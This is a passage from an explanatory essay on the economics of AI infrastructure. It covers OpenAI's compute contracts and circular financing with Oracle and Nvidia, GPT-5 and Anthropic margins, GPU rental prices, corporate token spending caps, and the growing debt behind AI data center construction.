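OpenAI needed far more computing than it could pay for while it waited for this revenue. Microsoft had supplied most of its computing. On April 28, 2025, SemiAnalysis published *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze*, by Patel, Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros and Maya Barkin, about a 1.5-gigawatt slowdown in the data centers Microsoft was building for itself. The subtitle also listed weak adoption of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

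That suggests the firm did not defend every AI investment. But the same subtitle also said that Oracle and Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture, were building faster. SemiAnalysis was reporting that construction had moved from one company to others, a much milder claim than saying the industry was building too much.

In September, Patel said on the podcast Invest Like The Best that OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft had "soured some". OpenAI was competing with companies that could pay for data centers out of their profits, and even Meta was seeking about $30 billion of outside money for a site in Louisiana. OpenAI needed somebody else to buy the chips, rent them to it, and trust it to pay. Patel had argued in 2024 that the computing has to come before the revenue, so by his reasoning OpenAI had to move quickly.

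Patel put the rent at $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each gigawatt, on five-year contracts. OpenAI had signed a $300 billion contract with Oracle. If spread evenly over five years, the payments would be $60 billion a year, nearly four times OpenAI's run-rate revenue at the time and more than its run-rate revenue in November 2026. Patel estimated that Oracle would make about $100 billion in profit if OpenAI paid in full. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would be left with the chips and a growing debt.

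### Who loses if OpenAI cannot pay

Nvidia had also agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as OpenAI built 10 gigawatts of data centers with Nvidia's chips. OpenAI was paying Oracle, Oracle was paying Nvidia, and Nvidia was paying OpenAI. Patel joked that the arrangement looked like an "infinite money glitch". Critics called such deals circular, or "round tripping", because a supplier that gives its customer money to buy its products can report sales that it funded itself.

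Patel agreed this was partly true and worked through the financing of the first gigawatt. It would cost about $50 billion to build, of which about $35 billion would go to Nvidia. Nvidia would put in $10 billion, and OpenAI would have to raise the other $40 billion from lenders, infrastructure funds or a partner like Oracle.

At a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia makes a gross profit of about $26 billion on sales of $35 billion. By Patel's figures, it was handing over 38% of that profit, though he said roughly half. If OpenAI's shares became worthless, Nvidia would still have about $16 billion of the profit. Patel saw the investment as a hidden price cut in exchange for OpenAI shares, and the cut works out at 29%. Nvidia had a competitive reason to lower its price, because Google and Amazon were willing to pay up front for data centers full of their own chips.

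This answers the accusation that the money goes round in a circle, since four-fifths of it comes from people who expect to be repaid. It also shows that Nvidia had protected itself well, but not that the data center will earn back its cost.

The company that owns the data center takes most of the risk. If it spends $50 billion on one gigawatt and rents it to OpenAI for $12.5 billion a year, the middle of Patel's range, it collects $62.5 billion over five years. If OpenAI stops paying after two years and the owner can find new tenants only at half the rent, it collects $43.75 billion over the same period, which is less than it spent even before paying for power, staff and interest. If it borrowed $40 billion of the $50 billion, it loses its own $10 billion first, and its lenders bear any further losses.

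The owner is safe if rents don't fall, and they rose after October 2025. But OpenAI rents so much computing that its failure would probably push rents down just when the owners needed new customers. Nvidia would then lose orders as well as the value of its shares, so the circular deals make it more likely that one company's bad year will hurt its suppliers.

Patel was confident that models would keep improving with more computing, but each step needed about ten times as much. He said that if progress stopped after companies had raised their spending from $50 billion to $500 billion, the $500 billion would never earn a return.

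### What GPT-5 earned

To pay rents like these, OpenAI needs money left over after serving its customers. Sevilla and colleagues estimated how much it had left while GPT-5 was its main model, from August 7 to December 11, 2025. They drew on press reports and statements by OpenAI, and in March 2026 they raised their estimate of the computing costs. Their revenue figure covers everything OpenAI sold in those four months, including older models.

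| August to December 2025 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6B |
| Inference, for paying and free users | $4B |
| Staff who ran the products | $1B |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5B |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2B |
| Research and development in the four months before release | $5B |

Subtracting inference costs from revenue leaves about $2 billion, a gross margin of roughly 30%. Conventional software companies usually have margins of 60% to 80%. OpenAI roughly broke even after its other running costs, and probably made a loss after paying Microsoft the share of revenue, about 20%, that press reports say it owed.

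None of this counts the cost of developing GPT-5, which was roughly $5 billion. At $2 billion of gross profit every four months, OpenAI would have needed ten months to earn that back, but it replaced the model after four because competitors were catching up. The $5 billion estimate leaves out earlier research that helped produce GPT-5 and includes work that will help later models. When Sevilla and colleagues added the next model, GPT-5.2, and its first three months of sales, gross profit rose to about $4 billion, but development costs rose to more than $7 billion.

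By their figures, OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025. It spent about $8.8 billion on inference and $8.3 billion on computing for research, a total of roughly $17 billion. Even if it had spent all its revenue on computing, it would have needed about $4 billion more from investors. Investors therefore funded some of the rent that cloud companies reported as AI revenue.

Sevilla and colleagues did not find this alarming and thought it "very possible" that AI companies would become profitable. Uber lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year, and OpenAI's revenue was tripling annually. Epoch AI discloses commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic, though the estimates were less flattering than what the two companies' chief executives had been saying.

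OpenAI's run-rate revenue kept growing, from about $16 billion in September 2025 to roughly $50 billion a year later. It then stayed there for two months, about 20% below the company's own targets, according to Forlini. OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion, enough for almost three more years at that rate.

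## 2026: Revenue from tokens and the growing use of debt

In 2026 the best evidence for Patel's side came from businesses that buy tokens, mostly to write software. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) reports that Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $44 billion by May. ChatGPT's advertising revenue was tiny by comparison.

### From chips to revenue

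The Tokenomics Model, the workbook that SemiAnalysis sells to investors, starts with the AI chips that each large buyer owns or plans to buy. Analysts estimate how many tokens those chips can produce, which depends on the hardware, the design of the AI model and the type of work. They also track how many tokens people use through apps, direct sales to developers and products such as Cursor. SemiAnalysis reconciles the supply and demand figures, then calculates revenue, profit and each owner's ROIC.

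The link between chips and revenue comes down to

annual revenue per megawatt = tokens sold per second × seconds in a year × price per token.

Anthropic's Opus 4.7 costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, but Nishball and colleagues put the average price for SemiAnalysis' coding work at $0.99 per million. That work involves about 300 tokens read for each one written, and Anthropic has already processed and stored more than 90% of what the model reads, for which it charges only $0.50 per million.

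At that price, earning $50 million a year from one megawatt requires selling about 1.6 million tokens a second. A megawatt powers roughly 480 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, so that is about 3,300 tokens per chip every second. Revenue halves if the price halves or half the chips sit idle.

Owning chips does not guarantee sales either. SemiAnalysis had predicted that Microsoft's revenue growth would speed up, partly because of its large fleet of rental chips. O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos (2026) admitted in *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* that the prediction was wrong. Microsoft had kept many of its new GPUs for Copilot and its own researchers. The company said that Azure, its cloud business, would have grown by over 40% if Azure had received all of the new GPUs.

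### What a day of Claude Code is worth

The same article, published on February 5, was mainly about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads a programmer's files, then plans and makes a series of changes. O'Laughlin and colleagues reported that it was writing 4% of public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. They forecast that it would write more than 20% of all daily commits by the end of 2026, and SemiAnalysis repeated the forecast in April. To reach 20%, Claude Code's share would have to grow by about 16% a month.

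Commits are a loose guide to revenue, since a commit may change only one line and public commits leave out most companies' private code. The article's financial forecast that Anthropic would grow much faster than OpenAI in 2026 has held up better. Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose nearly fivefold in about four months, while OpenAI's tripled in a year.

O'Laughlin and colleagues also claimed a return of 10 to 30 times the cost. They compared an agent costing $6 to $7 a day, roughly a $200 monthly subscription, with an American knowledge worker costing $350 to $500 a day. If the agent does a fraction f of a day's work that costs W, and the agent costs c, then

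return = f × W ÷ c.

A tenfold return requires the agent to do about $67 of work a day, or 13% to 19% of the worker's job. A thirtyfold return requires 40% to 57%. The article gives no measurements to support those fractions, and the calculation leaves out the time people spend checking the agent's work. Still, the subscription pays for itself if it saves only six to nine minutes of an eight-hour day.

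SemiAnalysis' own spending on Claude was far higher, reaching an annual rate of $10.95 million, or $30,000 a day. That is about $330 a day for each of the 90 employees Patel mentioned that year, fifty times the price in the article. A tenfold return on this spending would be worth about $110 million a year, roughly the revenue the firm expected from its entire business in 2026. A thirtyfold return would be worth about $330 million a year.

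Nishball and colleagues put the firm's token spending at about 30% of employee pay. The spending therefore breaks even if it makes the staff about 30% more productive, a plausible gain. The firm also says the tokens help it take market share from competitors, but that advantage would shrink if competitors bought the same tools.

Most developers spend much less. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's documentation, which puts average Claude Code use at $150 to $250 per developer per month. So $6 to $7 a day is a fair estimate for an ordinary user, but the high returns it implies don't apply to the heaviest users, who bring in much of the revenue.

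### Fifty million dollars per megawatt

In an August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Patel said that Anthropic's revenue had gone as high as $50 million per megawatt, or $50 billion a year for a gigawatt. The computing power cost about $10 million to $15 million per megawatt.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says a gigawatt of data center capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build, according to Futurum's *Is the NVIDIA DSX Reference Design the Real Collateral for $500B*. Patel estimated $40 billion to $50 billion for the servers and networking alone, so buildings and power plants could push the total above $60 billion. Even then, a data center would seem to earn that back in little more than a year.

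But the company that pays for the data center is usually not the one that sells the tokens. At ordinary rents, the owner receives $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, so it needs four to six years to recover $60 billion, not counting the cost of power, staff and interest. Patel had described OpenAI's contracts as lasting five years.

The $50 million also appears to cover only the computing that serves customers. Patel said that a lab could spend $10 on inference, earn $50 and put the profit into training. He estimated that labs used 40% of their computing for inference and 60% for research and training. If so, revenue per gigawatt would be much lower when averaged over all of a lab's computing.

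| One gigawatt for a year | All of it serves customers | 40% of it serves customers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue at $50M per megawatt | $50B | $20B |
| Cost of computing | $10B–$15B | $10B–$15B |
| Left for staff, sales and other costs | $35B–$40B | $5B–$10B |

SemiAnalysis has published a figure closer to the middle column. In *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) estimated revenue of about $42 million per megawatt of Anthropic's total computing in the second quarter. Fortune (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic expected revenue of $10.9 billion that quarter. That is an annual rate of $44 billion, which would come from only about one gigawatt at $42 million per megawatt.

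Patel said Anthropic had slightly less than two gigawatts at the start of the year and would have more than five by the end. If it had two gigawatts in the spring, it earned about $22 million per megawatt, close to the figure in the right-hand column. The lower figure also fits better with the small profits Anthropic expected.

Patel described $50 million as a high point. He thought the figure could stall or fall if safety concerns or regulation kept the labs from releasing their best models. Suppliers can also charge more. SpaceX had leased computing power to Anthropic and Google for $25 million to $40 million per megawatt, although Patel expected most computing power to cost less than $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027.

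He also expected labs to use a shrinking share of their computing for inference. He thought this had already begun, because Anthropic's monthly revenue gains had leveled off while its computing kept growing. Weaker demand would produce the same pattern, so the slowdown alone does not show which explanation is right.

### Profits at Amazon and Anthropic

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, earns more than rent by selling access to AI models, mainly Anthropic's, through its Bedrock service. Anthropic records the full sale as revenue, and AWS keeps a computing fee and a share of the sale. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated that Bedrock's Anthropic sales reached about $26 million per megawatt in the first quarter of 2026, with an operating margin of around 55%.

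AWS' overall operating margin rose 2.1 percentage points that quarter. Bedrock made up only 4% of AWS revenue but accounted for 30% of the growth in AWS' gross profit over the year. Amazon takes more risk in return, since no customer has committed to paying it rent for five years.

Other cloud companies did less well. Oracle and CoreWeave reported lower cloud profits than investors expected, and margins at Microsoft's Azure were falling. Google Cloud's margin rose, but Alphabet recorded $5.4 billion of costs that quarter, mainly for shared AI research, outside the cloud division. The profits at AWS are therefore good evidence that selling tokens is profitable, but much weaker evidence that renting out chips is.

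SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from −94% in 2024 to 38% in 2025 and to the mid-60s by late May 2026, although Nishball and colleagues had put it above 70% four weeks earlier. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic expected its first operating profit in the second quarter. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues noted that this forecast excluded pay in shares, which is a cost to the company's owners.

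*Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, July 8, 2026) forecast that Anthropic would make a profit of more than $1 billion in the third quarter, which had begun a week earlier. A profit of $1 billion on revenue of $10.9 billion is a margin of about 9%. The economist Brad DeLong, in *(SEMI-)CROSSPOST*, found the forecast plausible but described an arrangement in which "everyone else owns the iron and Anthropic takes the margin."

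Even a small operating profit matters to the debate because it is calculated after subtracting the cost of research and training. In 2025 OpenAI needed investors' money to pay for its computing. If Anthropic can pay for its computing out of sales, at least some of the rent that cloud companies collect comes from customers rather than investors.

### Old chips get more expensive

Rising rents for older chips also supported Patel's case. SemiAnalysis had described GPU rental as a buyers' market in March 2025, and the price of an H100 on a one-year contract fell to $1.70 an hour that October. By March 2026 it had risen almost 40%, to $2.35. SemiAnalysis found that some owners were renewing H100 contracts at the same price as two or three years earlier, and that a few of the new contracts ran to 2028.

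Demand from Anthropic and from users of open models, which anyone can download and run, explains part of the increase. A sharp rise in memory prices had also made servers more expensive. Some companies delayed or abandoned new clusters, so fewer new chips reached the rental market.

H100 rents rose even though new chips improved faster than Cahn expected. This is the first serious market test of his argument about depreciation, which predicted that newer, better chips would push down the value of old ones. Nishball and colleagues found that the best GB300 setup produced about 17 times as many tokens as the best H100 setup for about 70% more in total cost, or about ten times the output per dollar.

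Cahn was therefore right about the technology but has so far been wrong about the price. Higher rents also support companies' practice of spreading the cost of their chips over six years, which many financial analysts had criticized only months earlier. But the rents depend on the shortage, and SemiAnalysis itself said that large deliveries of GB300 chips during 2026 would test whether prices could stay high.

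A rental price of $2.35 an hour also does not make the H100 a great investment. Latent Space had calculated earlier that a buyer needed about $2.85 an hour to earn slightly more than 10% a year, even with every chip rented all the time. Below $1.65, the buyer would lose money over five years. Owners who had signed longer contracts at higher prices did better.

The State of AI reports that Nvidia later cited the same increase, from roughly $1.70 to $2.35, without naming its source. Nvidia's figures and dates match SemiAnalysis' index, so they probably aren't independent confirmation of it. SemiAnalysis builds the index from a survey of more than 100 market participants and checks it partly against deals it helped arrange.

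### Companies limit their token bills

Higher rents last only if customers keep buying tokens, and in 2026 the cost shocked some of them. Uber used up its annual budget for Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in four months, then set a limit of $1,500 a month per employee. At Meta, employees competed on a leaderboard of token use, and some had agents do research for hours just to use tokens.

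Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, said American businesses were privately "livid" about paying for tokens that created no value, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Managers interviewed for The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* described more practical responses. One software company with about 2,000 employees cut its costs by 30% by changing the default model.

Huang and colleagues talked to more than 50 business customers, some of them at an AI conference, and found that most companies had set a hard cap on spending. An aerospace manufacturer allowed $250 a month per employee, and some of its heaviest users spent that in four days. A large drug company allowed $500, while employees at Workday and Stripe had about $2,000. A travel company with 1,500 employees was spending a little under $10 million a year and had recently made a cheaper Claude model the default.

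SemiAnalysis concluded that the headlines were overblown and that the caps posed no material risk to AI budgets in the second half of the year. It blamed the worst cases on poor incentives and said the aerospace company was naive in its reluctance to automate tasks like email. The caps are still evidence against a tenfold return on every extra dollar, because a company that expected one would have little reason to stop at $250. The return may instead fall sharply as use increases.

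Spending is also very uneven. Among customers of Ramp, a corporate card provider, the median business spent $136 a year per employee on AI, a business at the 90th percentile spent about $7,300, and one at the 99th spent almost $90,000. Huang and colleagues saw the low median as a sign that spending could grow, but wrote that the current market depended on coding and on venture-backed AI companies that build their products on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. When those companies lose money, their investors are paying for part of this spending.

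At the end of June, Huang and colleagues expected sales of tokens to developers to keep growing at the current monthly pace for the foreseeable future. By August, Patel was describing smaller monthly gains at Anthropic. OpenAI's total revenue stopped growing for two months in the autumn.

### Cahn and Zitron on the size of the gap

Cahn still had much the same concern at the start of 2026. In his outlook for the year, published by Sequoia Capital, he estimated revenue from AI's end users at tens of billions of dollars a year, compared with trillions to be invested over five years. He thought suppliers were worried because their customers' customers were less healthy than the suppliers wished. He also expected startups to reach $1 billion in revenue faster than before.

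Revenue soon exceeded what he had described. OpenAI and Anthropic together had run-rate revenue of about $100 billion by July, according to Brookhart and colleagues. But spending also grew, and Patel put total AI capex for 2026 at a little over $1 trillion. That figure already includes data centers, so under Cahn's method it only has to be doubled to allow for the end user's 50% margin. This gives required revenue of about $2 trillion over the life of the assets, or $400 billion a year for five years.

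The two labs' revenue would have to quadruple to meet that alone, although the comparison leaves out what companies such as Google and Meta earn from AI in their own products. Patel expected capex of about $2 trillion in 2027, which would need another $4 trillion.

Zitron (2026), in *AI Had Better Work Out*, took a much harsher view, arguing that companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars to make "single-digit billions", and perhaps not even that. This is far too low as a figure for revenue, but it is close to SemiAnalysis' own forecast of Anthropic's annual profit, which works out at about $4 billion.

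Zitron was also concerned about who would lose money in a crash. Nine companies tied to AI made up about 46.5% of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, and stocks made up 37.9% of American household wealth. In 2024 Cahn had expected the harm to fall mainly on investors, but by 2026 investors included a large share of ordinary households, which makes a crash more costly but no more likely.

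### Borrowing trillions

In 2024, Patel was reassured that the boom was "not debt financed yet". By August 2026, he was saying that the hyperscalers were spending all their cash on capex and borrowing as well. They were on course to spend roughly $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel — and risk* (2026).

Patel estimated that AI capex would total about $11 trillion from 2024 to 2029. Companies would pay for $6 trillion in cash and borrow more than $5 trillion. A month earlier, Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) had estimated in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* that AI debt would exceed $7 trillion by 2029. Network World's *Nvidia’s next move?* reported the same debt figure and a total investment of $11.1 trillion. Depending on the estimate, debt would cover 45% to 63% of the spending.

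Interest at 6% on $5 trillion is $300 billion a year, three times the combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July. Patel said Meta had recently borrowed at 5% to 6% and guessed it would be willing to pay 8%. He also expected borrowing on this scale to raise interest rates for everyone else, which would slow construction.

The interest rate makes a big difference to a data center owner. In Patel's 2025 figures, a gigawatt costs $50 billion and rents for $12.5 billion a year. If the owner borrows $40 billion of that cost and repays it in equal installments over five years, it pays $9.5 billion a year at 6%, $10 billion at 8% and $11.9 billion at 15%. At 15%, only $0.6 billion a year is left for power, staff and recovering the $10 billion the owner put in, so the owner loses money unless the chips are still worth a lot when the contract ends.

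Nvidia has tried to make lenders more comfortable with that risk. On August 10, it announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure from outside investors. Less than two weeks earlier, Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, had warned in The Washington Post that there would be "a problem" if AI did not work out. SiliconANGLE pointed out that the firms had signed only memorandums of understanding and that the $500 billion was not a single funded pool.

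For some projects, Nvidia said it might guarantee part of the equipment's residual value, or its worth at the end of the financing. The support could cover up to 25% of a project, or $12.5 billion on a $50 billion data center. Futurum saw the plan as insurance for lenders' collateral, since lenders cannot predict how fast GPUs will lose value. Cahn had the same worry in June 2024. The guarantee would shift part of that risk to Nvidia, which would owe the most when used chips were cheap and customers had the least reason to buy new ones.
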